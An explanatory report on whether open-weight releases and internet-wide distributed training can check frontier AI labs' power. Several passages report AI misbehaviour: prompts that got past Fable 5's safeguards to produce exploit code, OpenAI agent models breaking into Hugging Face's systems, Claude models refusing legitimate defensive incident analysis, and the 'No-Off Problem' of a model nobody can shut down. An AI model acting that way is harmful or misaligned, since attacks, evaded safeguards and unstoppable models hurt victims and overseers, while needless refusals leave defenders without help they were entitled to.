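# Open weights and distributed training as checks on frontier AI labs

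## Who trains a model and who holds it

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Only a handful exist, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and each decides the price of its models, which uses to refuse and when to retire old versions. Open weights and distributed training are two proposed checks on that power. To release open weights, a developer publishes a trained model as a file that anyone can download. In distributed training, many independent computer owners pool their machines over the internet to train one model.

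Open weights change who holds a model and distributed training changes who can make one, though advocates often propose them together. Almost all the widely used open models, such as Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi and DeepSeek's models, were each trained in ordinary data centres under one company's control.

### Weights and how training sets them

A language model consists mainly of its weights (or parameters), billions of numbers in a fixed arrangement. During inference, a computer runs text through the weights as tokens, each a word or part of a word, and computes which token should come next. Anyone with the weights file and enough hardware can run inference and can also change the weights.

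Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which the model learns from a very large body of data. *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, describes how the chips process a batch of data, adjust the weights slightly to fit it better, and send the adjustment to all the other chips before the next batch. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that DeepSeek-V3 went through roughly 235,000 of these updates.

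Post-training comes next and shapes the model's skills and behaviour. Developers fine-tune the model on worked examples or use reinforcement learning, in which they score the model's own attempts and adjust the weights to favour the better ones. The model they start from is called the base model.

Pretraining can take far more compute than post-training. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts pretraining at 2.664 million chip-hours, an extension to longer texts at 119,000, and post-training at 5,000, or about 0.2% of the total. Reinforcement learning has grown in prominence since that model came out in December 2024, so the share may differ for later models, but it shows how little compute it can take to reshape a model that someone else has already pretrained.

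### Counting the computation

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on two numbers, such as a multiplication or an addition. Training compute is a total, in FLOP. The speed of a computer is a rate, in FLOP per second. For language models a simple rule gives the total:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The appendix of *CWM* (2025), a paper on a code-writing model, explains the factor of 6 in the rule for estimating training compute. In the forward pass, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes two operations. The backward pass, which works out how the weights should change, takes about twice as many operations because it needs one calculation for the weights and another for the inputs. This adds four operations, for a total of six. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues stated an early version of the rule in *Scaling Laws for Neural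 Language Models* (2020), and the research organization Epoch AI still uses it for its database of models, as its *Estimation* explains.

The word "active" matters for models like DeepSeek-V3. It is a mixture-of-experts model: it has 671 billion parameters in all, but for each token it uses only a selection of them, 37 billion. DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule then gives

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

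or 3.3e24 in the shorthand of the field. Putting in all 671 billion parameters would give a figure 18 times too high.

The hardware record provides a check on the figure of 3.3e24 FLOP. DeepSeek trained on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, so 2.664 million chip-hours is about 54 days. To perform that much computation in that time, the cluster had to sustain roughly 7e17 FLOP per second, or 3.4e14 per chip.

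The rule ignores the computation that grows with the length of the text, which Kaplan and colleagues drop because it is small when the text is short relative to the width of the model. It also covers only the training run itself. DeepSeek's published cost of $5.576 million, which assumes a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, likewise excludes the earlier research and trial runs. The rule's estimate and DeepSeek's figure therefore both understate what an outsider starting from nothing would need.

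Inference needs only the forward pass, about two operations per active parameter. For DeepSeek-V3 that is 7.4e10 FLOP per token, a third of the compute needed to train on one. The compute used in pretraining could process some 44 trillion tokens, so running a model takes almost any single user far less compute than training one. But all 671 billion parameters have to be in memory, even though most are idle at any moment, and at one byte each they fill about 670 gigabytes. Anyone may download such a model, but far fewer people can run it on their own machines. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, point out that running open-weight models at scale takes specialized hardware that costs more than most actors can afford.

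### Closed, open-weight and open-source models

Users can reach a closed model only through its developer's service or its partners' services. *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026), a commentary from the American think tank Brookings, gives Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT as examples. An open-weight model has weights that anyone may download, usually without the training data or code. An open-source model comes with all three, so that others can reproduce it.

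Developers use the term "open-source" loosely. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* calls its model, whose weights can be downloaded, open-source, and describes Llama and Qwen the same way. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has a stricter definition for AI. Version 1.0 requires that people be free to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose without asking permission. To do this, they need the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

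*The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* requires developers to share only the data they legally can because, the Initiative explains, the law does not allow them to distribute all raw data freely. This is more lenient than the meaning of "open-source" given above. Even so, few well-known models meet the definition. Slides from the OSPO Alliance (2025), a network for open-source offices, list OLMo, Pythia and LLM360's K2 as open-source AI, and Llama and Mixtral among those that do not comply.

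A fully open release gives people a model's weights, data and code, so they know how to train it again, but it doesn't give them the compute. Retraining a model on the scale of DeepSeek-V3 would take another 3.3e24 FLOP.

### Three meanings of "distributed"

Engineers first used "distributed training" for any run that uses more than one chip. Kryś and colleagues observe that every frontier model is distributed in that sense, so the term no longer distinguishes one from another. DeepSeek's 2,048 chips, for example, had one owner and worked as one machine over purpose-built links. The connection between servers carried 50 gigabytes per second, several thousand times the 60 megabits per second that Epoch AI takes as a typical home upload speed.

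Distributed training can also mean that one company spreads a run over several of its own data centres. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across neighbouring buildings, and Nvidia tested the training of a 340-billion-parameter model between two sites 1,000 km apart, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* Companies have reason to do this because it is hard to find several gigawatts of electricity in one place. Epoch AI analysed a hypothetical run over 23 sites on 4,800 km of dedicated fibre and found that the network would add less than 1% to the cost of building the data centres. Spreading a run this way would not change how much control the company has. Transformer reported in March 2025 that only about a dozen companies owned data centres with enough computing power for a frontier model, even counting all of each company's locations together.

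Finally, distributed training can mean training over the internet on computers that belong to many independent owners, and this report uses the term only in that sense from here on. Other sources reverse or mix the labels "distributed" and "decentralized". Kryś and colleagues reserve "distributed" for one coordinator with many sites and call the community version "decentralised". Epoch AI uses "decentralized" for both, and Transformer uses it mostly for the big companies' multi-site runs.

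Their definition of "decentralised" requires both independent owners and the absence of a central coordinator. They concede that no training protocol had reached full decentralization by 2025. Many people can own the computers in a training run while one organization decides who takes part and what they train.

### The grid

Kryś and colleagues sort training runs by the number of parties and the number of locations. The number of locations hardly matters for a question about power, so the grid below shows the number of parties and who ends up with the weights.

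| | Outsiders cannot download the full weights | Anyone can download the weights |
|---|---|---|
| **One organization trains the model in tightly connected data centres** | Claude and the GPT models behind ChatGPT: the developer holds the weights | DeepSeek, Qwen, Llama |
| **Many independent owners train the model over the internet** | Pluralis's proposal: the participants hold the model collectively, and none of them has all of it | INTELLECT-1, Covenant-72B |

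The top right cell holds nearly all the open models that people use. Whoever paid for the training decides whether to release each model, so a company can publish one and keep the next one private.

The bottom right cell has entries too, though smaller ones. INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model that approved participants trained on a trillion tokens, comes to 6e22 FLOP. Covenant-72B has 72 billion parameters and was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, which by the same rule comes to about 4.8e23 FLOP, a seventh of the figure for DeepSeek-V3. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the training as permissionless, meaning that anyone could take part without approval.

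Pluralis Research, a company that works on training over the internet, proposes the unusual arrangement in the bottom left cell, in which each participant holds only a slice of the model. In *Unextractable Protocol Models*, Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026) describe a way to keep changing the slices so that pieces collected at different times do not fit together, which would let the network charge for access. They have tried it on models of up to about a billion parameters. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024) describes a matching form of ownership, in which contributors receive rights to run the model in proportion to the compute they provide. The code and data could be public, so this arrangement is nearly the reverse of an open-weight release, where outsiders get the weights and usually little else.

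The grid sorts models by their pretraining, but later stages can happen elsewhere. Prime Intellect, the company that organized INTELLECT-1, also used a network of more than 800 nodes to post-train QwQ-32B, an existing model. Such a run distributes the last part of training but still depends on someone else's base model.

### What a counterweight would have to do

In this debate, a counterweight is anything that limits what a frontier lab can charge, refuse, impose or decide alone. That definition is too broad to test, but it breaks down into six functions, and a model or network may perform some and fail at others.

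| Function | What would show that it works |
|---|---|
| An alternative supplier | A customer whom a lab turns away can get comparable work done elsewhere |
| Pressure on price | The labs charge less than they would if nobody else offered a comparable model |
| Access that nobody can withdraw | The model keeps working after its developer ends the service, changes the terms or closes the account |
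| Inspection | Outsiders can examine and test the model itself without the developer's consent |
| Freedom to modify | Users can retrain the model for purposes that its developer would not serve |
| The ability to produce the next generation | If the current developers stopped releasing weights, others could train a newer and better model |

An episode from July 2026 illustrates the first function. After OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the main public host of open models, the company tried to investigate with Claude models. The Claude models refused much of the work because their safeguards did not distinguish between analysing an attack and carrying one out. According to Brookings, Hugging Face then made progress with a compressed version of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. This is a single case reported by the company involved, but it is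 the kind of evidence the test requires. It also suggests a drawback of the fifth function. The Brookings commentary accepts the criticism that open-weight models lack the guardrails of closed ones, and a user who is free to modify a model can also remove whatever guardrails it has.

The first five functions require someone other than the lab being checked to hold model weights. For supply and price, that can be a rival lab with its own closed model, and competition between labs already serves these two functions to some extent. For secure access, inspection and modification, the user or someone the user trusts must have the weights. A model in the bottom left cell of the grid could therefore offer a different supplier and a different price, but outsiders couldn't download and examine it, just as they can't with Claude.

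The sixth function requires that others besides the frontier labs be able to train models. Training DeepSeek-V3 took 3.3e24 FLOP, and holding a copy doesn't provide the compute for another training run of that size. The holder can fine-tune the copy, perhaps for a few thousand chip-hours, and keep it useful for years while frontier models keep improving. Kryś and colleagues therefore expect training by many owners to matter most if the companies that now publish their weights stop doing so.

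Developers outside the frontier labs need not use distributed training. A new company, a university consortium or a government with its own cluster could train a model in the ordinary centralized way. Distributed training therefore adds a check on the labs only if it supplies capacity that none of these would.

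## The case for released weights as the counterweight

People who see released weights as the main check on the frontier labs accept that a few companies will go on training the best models in their own data centres. They argue that this is tolerable as long as some of those companies release their models' weights. Their case has four premises.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall them. The developer of a closed model can refuse a request, raise the price or switch the model off. If the developer of an open-weight model deletes the original or goes bankrupt, the other copies still work. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn points out that governments can't take them back either. A government could still forbid companies to host or use the model. A customer who rents the model from a cloud provider could also lose that account, but any other provider with the weights can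 offer the identical model, whereas a provider needs Anthropic's consent to offer Claude.

One well-funded release can serve everyone. DeepSeek paid for V3's pretraining, so people who download the weights don't have to. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* argues that most governments, universities and startups will never have the resources to build a frontier model, so they will adapt open ones to their own languages, laws and software. Developers have already made more than 200,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models. On this view, providing a check on frontier labs takes very few funders, perhaps only one per generation of models.

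A user who can switch to an open model has bargaining power with a closed lab. Suppose a company could do a year's work with an open model for $40,000, a closed model's better work is worth another $30,000 to it, and switching would cost $10,000. The lab can then charge up to $80,000 before the company gains by leaving. Without the open model, the limit would be whatever the work is worth to the company or whatever a rival lab charges. The same reasoning applies to refusals and contract terms. The company may never have to switch, because the lab only has to believe that it would.

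Finally, who paid for the training matters little once the weights are released. A developer, Chinese or otherwise, can't see what people do with a copy on their own hardware, and it can't change that copy. But not all advocates fully accept this premise. Just Security also argues that the country whose models become the building blocks of other people's systems will have lasting influence over security and standards. These claims can both be true, because the developer loses control of the copy but its choices about data and behaviour remain in the weights until someone trains them out. People who build on one company's models may also come to depend on its next release.

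Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made a large part of this case in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, an essay published with the release of Llama 3.1 in July 2024. He wrote that developers want to control their own models and avoid being tied to a closed supplier. He also explained that Meta could give away such an expensive model without undercutting its business because it didn't depend on selling access to models. Meta has since kept its leading models closed. People who downloaded the Llama weights in 2024 can still use them, but they have no right to the models Meta trains next.

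### The July 2026 letter

The most prominent recent statement of the case for released weights is an open letter to American policymakers. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), two things prompted it. Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the American frontier at a fraction of the cost, and the Trump administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese labs it accused of stealing American research through distillation (training one model on another's outputs).

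Nvidia's copy of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated July 24, contains four requests. The signatories want policymakers to:

- expand access to compute for startups and researchers;
- invest in shared datasets, tools and evaluation methods;
- avoid premature restrictions on open models;
- treat distillation as a legitimate technique, and deal with unlawful uses of closed models through targeted legal and commercial measures.

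The signatories argue that released weights let organizations build on an advanced model without training one or paying frontier prices for every task, and without being locked into a single provider. They also argue that relying on a few closed models is a security risk because each is a single point of failure. They concede that the original developer loses control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Users are protected because a release cannot be revoked, but critics consider releases dangerous for the same reason.

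Twenty-five organizations signed at first, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face, Mistral and Palantir. Google, Amazon, OpenAI and SpaceX joined later, as did Prime Intellect, the company behind the INTELLECT-1 distributed training run. By August 3, Microsoft counted more than 270 signatories on its page for the letter. The software developer Simon Willison credits Microsoft with organizing it. In *Open letters about AI development* (2026), he interprets the letter as an attempt to prevent limits on open models after what happened to Fable 5 in June.

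Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a post on July 27 that the company had never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He agreed that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition in at least some uses. But he disputed the signatories' claims about safety, and thought broad access was at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders.

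None of the four requests commits a signatory to publishing anything. OpenAI and Google sell their leading models as closed services and could sign without changing that. Fortune (2026) questioned the companies' motives, and some have an obvious commercial interest because Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs the models, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out the machines. The list is good evidence that much of the American industry wants releases to stay legal, but weak evidence about what the signatories will release.

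### Access withdrawn in June 2026

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, the company received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from both versions, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the directive.

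Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both versions for every customer that day, even though the directive did not require it to cut off Americans. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the government was recalling a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people because of one narrow way around its safeguards.

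Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the directive to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found prompts that got past the safeguards. The prompts led Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Other models that Anthropic tested, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities and produced the same demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong reason to want this result. If the results are right, the government took a closed model away from everyone over a capability also available in a model from a leading open-weight developer.

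The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day after being unavailable for about nineteen days. A new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, now blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that it also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often, so customers regained access on somewhat worse terms.

OpenAI accepted a milder restriction, opening a limited preview of GPT-5.6 on June 26 at the government's request. Accounts of the terms differ. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that the government first had to clear each customer, and The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026) described about 20 individually approved partners. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company had shared the partners' participation with the government,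 and adds that such a process should not become the long-term default. OpenAI scheduled the public launch for July 9. A White House official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the companies alone decide on releases and that the government had neither required nor granted permission. Even on the official's account, most customers had to wait about two weeks because OpenAI agreed to a government request.

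Advocates of open weights can fairly count both cases as evidence for their first premise. One company controlled access to each model, so a single letter or request to that company was enough to cut off its customers. Oren Michels, who runs Barndoor AI, told Dawn that anything built to depend on one frontier model becomes much less reliable when that model can suddenly disappear. Neither case shows a lab abusing its position, because the pressure came from the government and both labs objected.

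The cases are weaker evidence that open weights would have solved the problem. Anthropic's other models and those of its rivals stayed available throughout, so customers lost the best model but could still use good ones. Some of these were open, including Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which came out around the same time and, Dawn reports, performed nearly as well as the leading closed models on several benchmarks. To keep Fable 5 itself, though, customers would have needed its weights, which Anthropic has never published.

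### The Hugging Face investigation

The investigation at Hugging Face in July is a more direct test, because an open model did work that closed ones had refused. To reconstruct events, investigators had to submit large quantities of real attack commands and malicious code, which set off the closed models' guardrails (Hugging Face (2026), in *Security incident disclosure*). The company's later timeline covers about 17,600 of the attacker's actions between July 9 and July 13 (quoted by Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*).

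They ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines instead. It helped them decipher most of the attacker's encrypted code, and Hugging Face says that AI analysis took hours where such work usually takes days. Because they ran the model themselves, the attacker's data, including the stolen passwords and keys in it, never left the company. Anthropic, by contrast, requires Fable 5 customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it can investigate misuse.

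Hugging Face's business includes hosting open models, and it was among the first to sign the July letter, so it has an interest in this story. OpenAI, whose models carried out the attack, confirms part of the account, saying that Hugging Face had already begun reconstructing events with open models when OpenAI's staff made contact. Hugging Face has named only two closed models that refused the work, Claude Opus and Fable, and another might have accepted it. Fable had returned with its stricter classifier less than two weeks earlier, but nobody has shown that the change contributed to its refusal, and Opus refused too.

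A lab could answer that it should give vetted defenders a less restricted version, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5, which would help investigators the lab had approved in advance. Hugging Face instead advised that, before an incident happens, defenders should choose and check a capable model they can run themselves. It also wrote that the episode is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. The advice to run a model in-house suits organizations with their own hardware and skilled staff. A small company under attack would probably have to rent GLM-5.2 from someone else, which would avoid the refusals but send sensitive data outside the company.

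### Whether there will be a next release

Once enough people hold a model's weights, access to that model can't be revoked, but this doesn't guarantee that anyone will release the next one. Customers' bargaining power depends on new releases, because their threat to leave a closed lab weakens as open models fall behind. In the earlier example, the company could refuse to pay more than $80,000 because the closed model was worth only $30,000 more to it than the open one. If closed models improve and no new open model appears, that difference might grow to $200,000, and the lab could then charge up to $250,000, even though the old weights would work as well as before.

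Advocates reply that the supply of open models doesn't depend on any one company's goodwill. Brookings lists Poolside and Reflection in the United States, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai in China, and Mistral in France among the companies working with open weights. These developers kept publishing their models when Meta closed its leading ones. They and others earn money by adapting models for customers, hosting them and selling agents that carry out business tasks. Governments also have reasons to favour releases if Just Security is right that widely used models bring influence.

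This is more reassuring if the developers would stop for separate reasons. If each of the six had an even chance of ending its releases over some period, and their decisions were independent, the chance that all six would stop is one in 64. But three of them are Chinese, and the Chinese government could stop all three with one decision. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Dawn that if governments consider models at the level of Mythos risky, China will not want them to be open either. Rivalry between countries protects the supply of released weights if one company changes its strategy or one government bans releases, but much less if models reach a level of capability that every government would rather keep closed.

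## The case for distributed training as the lasting counterweight

Open releases work as a check on frontier labs only while somebody keeps paying to train models and giving away the weights. Several companies that build distributed training networks consider this arrangement too fragile. They want many people to be able to train models, as well as have copies of them.

Alexander Long, the founder of Pluralis Research, called for an "open, uncensored, decentralized, publicly owned" competitor to the few companies that dominate the field in *Decentralized Training Looms* (2024). Prime Intellect (2024) wants anyone to be able to contribute compute, money or code to a model and share in its ownership. Gensyn's *GPT@home* proposes an open protocol that lets anyone connect any device and train whatever they like. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* presents its Psyche network as a way to create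 models that no single entity controls. Covenant AI's *Checkpoint-One*, a progress report on Covenant-72B, stresses that the run was permissionless.

All five companies have a commercial stake. Pluralis raised $7.6 million from investors, as Weiss (2025) reported in Fortune. Prime Intellect raised $5.5 million in its first round and now sells reinforcement learning tools to more than 6,000 customers, according to the venture firm Intel Capital. Gensyn builds the infrastructure its essay calls for, Nous Research charges for access to models, and Covenant AI built its platforms on Bittensor, a blockchain with its own token. Some of the companies also have financial ties to one another. The investment firm CoinFund backed both Pluralis and Prime Intellect, and Gensyn's Ben Fielding invested in Prime Intellect.

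### From a sponsor's discretion to a shared pool

*Protocol Learning, Protocol Models and the Great Convergence* (Long 2024) starts by observing that open AI needs at least one very large company, or a state, to keep releasing expensive base models. *A Third Path* (Long 2025) gives Llama as an example, since outsiders can't help build the next version and get only what Meta decides to release. The rest of the argument builds on this dependence, but some of its steps are better supported than others.

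| Step | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| Open weights exist at a sponsor's discretion | Empirical, and true of nearly all the open models in wide use |
| Giving away an expensive model is not a lasting business | An assumption about what else sponsors can earn |
| Sponsors will therefore stop, or governments will stop them | A prediction |
| Only people who can train can replace what sponsors withhold | True almost by definition for a new base model |
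| No single group outside the labs can afford a cluster | Empirical: plausible at the frontier, false at smaller scales |
| People must therefore pool their computers | An inference, which fails if they can pool money instead |

Long doubts the business because free releases suit a company that is behind and wants developers to adopt its models. As the cost of training rises to hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, the company eventually needs a return. He also expects developers to train on more private data, which would make publishing the weights a legal risk. But he accepts that a company can earn money in ways other than charging for access, as long as its total earnings exceed the training cost. A company that sells chips, hosting or custom versions could meet that condition and still publish its weights. A sponsor can change its mind, as Meta's retreat shows, but not every sponsor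 has to.

Long also argues against taking reassurance from falling prices. He writes that the price of kerosene fell from 26 cents a gallon to 5 over thirty years while Standard Oil gained a complete monopoly. AI could likewise become cheap and still belong to a few companies, because the big technology firms already own the products through which most people will use it. If he is right, low prices alone are poor evidence that a check on the labs is working. But the same point is a problem for Pluralis, since a model owned by a network would also need a way to reach users.

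The claim about cost is most convincing at the frontier. If the trend in training compute holds, Gensyn expects the largest runs to use about 2e29 FLOP by 2030, roughly 60,000 times as much as DeepSeek-V3. It estimates that such a run would take the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips.

Volunteers alone could not match that. The largest volunteer network, Folding@home, simulates proteins on home computers. Long's *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* puts the network's peak at 1.2 exaFLOPS (1.2e18 FLOP per second) in March 2020. Meta planned to own 350,000 H100s by the end of 2024, which Long puts at about 350 exaFLOPS. Paid networks have grown much larger. Bitcoin miners drew about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, roughly 70 times what Meta's chips would use, and Long infers that paying contributors could bring together more computing power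 for AI than any company owns.

Bitcoin is a loose analogy, though. Long compares electricity use because mining involves no floating-point arithmetic, and Gensyn concedes that training has requirements that mining lacks. Miners also earn coins they can sell immediately, whereas Long writes that a share in a model is worthless before the model is trained. People run an enormous number of machines to earn bitcoin, but it remains an assumption that they would do the same for a share in an AI model.

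Much of Long's argument depends on this assumption, because he expects users to move to the best model and thinks the largest pool of computers will produce it. He doesn't claim that distributed training has to be cheaper.

### How Protocol Learning would pay for itself

In Pluralis's scheme, Protocol Learning, each participant holds a block of consecutive layers of the model. A participant's computer receives the previous block's output, runs its own layers and sends the result to the next block, so nobody needs the whole model to help train it. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which 330 contributed nodes trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model split into seven blocks.

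Contributors earn single-use credentials that give the right to run the model. A hospital that wants to run a query, for example, buys a credential from a contributor and uses it. The network then issues a new credential to the contributors, who can sell that one too. Long would give early contributors a larger share because they take more risk.

He considered paying a fixed rate for each operation but rejected it because the organizer would need a lot of money in advance, and contributors would have no reason to care whether the model was any good. With shares, someone who has an idea but no capital only needs to persuade computer owners that the model will earn more than their contribution costs.

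This solves the funding problem only if nobody can get a full copy of the weights. Suppose 1,000 contributors each spend $10,000 on a run. To recover the $10 million, the network must charge users more than it costs to run the model. If one contributor obtained all the weights, they could offer the same model at little more than running cost, and the customers would leave. Economists call the ability to keep out people who don't pay excludability. The sponsor of an ordinary open-weight release gives it up and has to earn its money elsewhere. A closed lab has excludability because it keeps the weights to itself, and Pluralis wants a network of contributors to have it too.

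An attacker could still collect every block of a divided model by repeatedly leaving and rejoining under new names. Long and colleagues therefore change the blocks in step, so that those collected at different times don't work together. In a simplified example, one block multiplies its input by 6 and the next multiplies by 5, for a combined factor of 30. If the network doubles the first number and halves the second, the combined factor is still 30. But an attacker who kept the old 6 and later collected the new 2.5 would get 15. The real method multiplies the weights on one side of each boundary between blocks by a random matrix and those on the other side by its inverse. The participants then discard both matrices.

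To test the protection, they mismatched the pieces of a one-billion-parameter Llama model and then tried to repair it with further training. This took about 60% of the compute needed to train the model from scratch. A thief would still have to spend more than half of what training costs, but Long's original standard was that extraction should cost more than training. They ran the experiments on a single machine, and the method assumes that most participants are honest.

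This protection requires giving up free downloads, because Protocol Learning spreads training among many people by preventing any of them from holding the complete model. Long calls this the "single compromise" and argues that public code and data make a model easier to audit than published weights do. But Long and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can inspect or disable the weights. Users also couldn't keep a copy that works after the network shuts down, and anyone who wanted to retrain the model would need the other participants to agree.

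Other companies in the movement have not made this trade. Lidin and colleagues released Covenant-72B under an Apache licence, which lets anyone download and reuse it, and Nous Research says it supports the "unrestricted availability" of open models. Prime Intellect's founding plan mentions "programmable licenses" as a source of funding, but anyone can download the weights of INTELLECT-1. Users get all the benefits of open weights, but the companies are giving away something that was expensive to make, which Long says cannot last. A network can reward contributors in its own token for a while even if the model earns nothing, but Gensyn warns that such schemes can attract plenty of computing power without creating demand for it.

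### Data, vetoes and idle machines

Another argument for distributed training, which doesn't depend on who owns the model, concerns whose values the model reflects. Nous Research objects that centralized development all but guarantees systems built around a closed company's idea of "alignment". Vincent Weisser, a co-founder of Prime Intellect, told The Generalist that the biggest risk is a "very narrow monoculture". Long's *Protocol Learning* paper gives the example of AI tutors. If most students learn what an oligopoly is, and whether it is bad, from tutors built on a few models, the developers of those models will shape what a generation believes.

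Distributed training would help if it led to more models trained on different data. It doesn't by itself give each participant a say in that data. Nous, for example, chose the mix of web text and code for Psyche's first large run. Long answers that contributors choose which runs to join, so a run whose design nobody likes will attract no computers. That gives some influence, but only to people with hardware. Publishing the data doesn't require a distributed network, since OLMo's and K2's developers published theirs after training in the ordinary way.

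A second claim is that no single person or authority could veto the model. In June 2026, the US government reached every Fable 5 customer through one company. Pluralis's model would keep running as long as enough machines stayed online to hold all its blocks, and to stop it the government would have to find the owners one by one. This would also make a dangerous model hard for anyone to stop, which Long calls the "No-Off Problem" and considers the main risk of his own proposal. Contributors who earn money from the model would be reluctant to disconnect. He suggests that outsiders could spend money to sabotage a dangerous training run with bad updates, but this works only if the network is poor at detecting them, so protecting the network from cheats also makes it harder to stop in an emergency. Long still thinks that shared governance and a public design would make AI safer overall, but he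 offers arguments rather than evidence.

Finally, advocates want to use hardware that currently sits idle. Gensyn mentions laptops, gaming computers and eventually phones, and Long adds that these machines don't need the cooling that makes up about 40% of a data centre's operating costs. Pluralis's run used mostly consumer chips, but each participant in Covenant-72B needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips or the equivalent. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, estimates that there were around 20 participants, which makes about 160 chips.

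### Whether people have to pool computers

A single organization can rent 160 chips. Outsiders who want to train a model could therefore pool their money and rent a cluster, which would avoid slow connections and the need to check strangers' work.

Covenant AI compared Covenant-72B mainly with K2, a 65-billion-parameter model that MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, and its partners trained in an ordinary cluster. They trained K2 on 1.4 trillion tokens, which comes to about 5.5e23 FLOP, slightly more compute than Covenant-72B used. In tests by Lidin and colleagues, each model beat the other on some benchmarks. So the largest of these distributed runs matched what a university-led project had already done without a distributed network.

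Consortia have done this too. About 1,000 researchers from more than 70 countries designed BLOOM, a language model whose final training run took 117 days and cost about €3 million, and they released everything. The AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 200 organizations, is now trying a more ambitious project. *Project Tapestry* argues, much as Long does, that open weights don't let people take part in pretraining, and proposes that institutions develop a model together while each keeps local control. By July 2026, the AI Alliance counted 36 organizations in the project, planned a first base model by the end of the year, and hoped to raise $25 million by then for a fund that would also pay for data, tools and research. At DeepSeek's assumed rental price, $25 million would cover about four final training runs of DeepSeek-V3, but no research or staff. That is enough for a useful model, but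 far too little for a frontier model if Long is right about what one costs.

Long anticipated this objection, arguing that whoever awards the grants can dictate the research, may pay for only one model, and may not have enough compute for the next. Jake Brukhman, the founder of CoinFund, makes a broader version of this argument in Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026). He writes that a network of millions of devices cannot be "outspent, sanctioned, or seized" as a data centre can.

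This is a fair point about any one host, but there can be several. If a European consortium loses its funding, a university in Abu Dhabi can still train a model. The distributed runs so far have also used far fewer than millions of devices, and they have had their own single points of failure. Covenant-72B's participants, for example, exchanged their updates through storage at one company, Cloudflare. Long concedes that if an organizer has to raise the money and pay contributors a fixed rate, the benefit of a distributed run is unclear unless it is cheaper than a centralized one.

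A distributed training network would be most useful if every capable host came under pressure at once. Suppose the American, Chinese and European governments all banned training above some level outside a few licensed labs. They could easily find a university's cluster, but thousands of privately owned machines would be much harder to find. However, the owners of those machines would be breaking the law, and few legitimate businesses would pay to use the model, so Protocol Learning would lose the revenue that is supposed to sustain it.

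## The case that neither one checks the frontier labs

Some critics doubt that released weights or distributed training would take much power from anyone, because every model still needs chips, data centres and customers, and a few companies control most of these. Others accept that released weights limit what the labs can do, but object that releasing them also gives dangerous capabilities to criminals and hostile governments.

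### What a release leaves unchanged

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West set out the infrastructure objection in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (Nature, 2024). They argue that publishing a model doesn't give competitors the other things they need, such as computing power, training data and a way to reach customers. Openness can even strengthen the company that releases the model, because outsiders improve it without pay and the company can use their work in its own products.

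*Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*, a submission from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, argues that the leading providers' advantage is shifting from the weights to what surrounds them, including the systems that run the model, the safety tools and the paperwork that large customers need. An organization that downloads a model gets none of this and has to hire scarce engineers to build it or combine services from several vendors. About 75% of the world's AI compute is in the United States and 5–6% is in the European Union, so a European ministry can download a model as easily as an American company can but has far fewer machines nearby to run it on.

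### The cost of running Kimi K3

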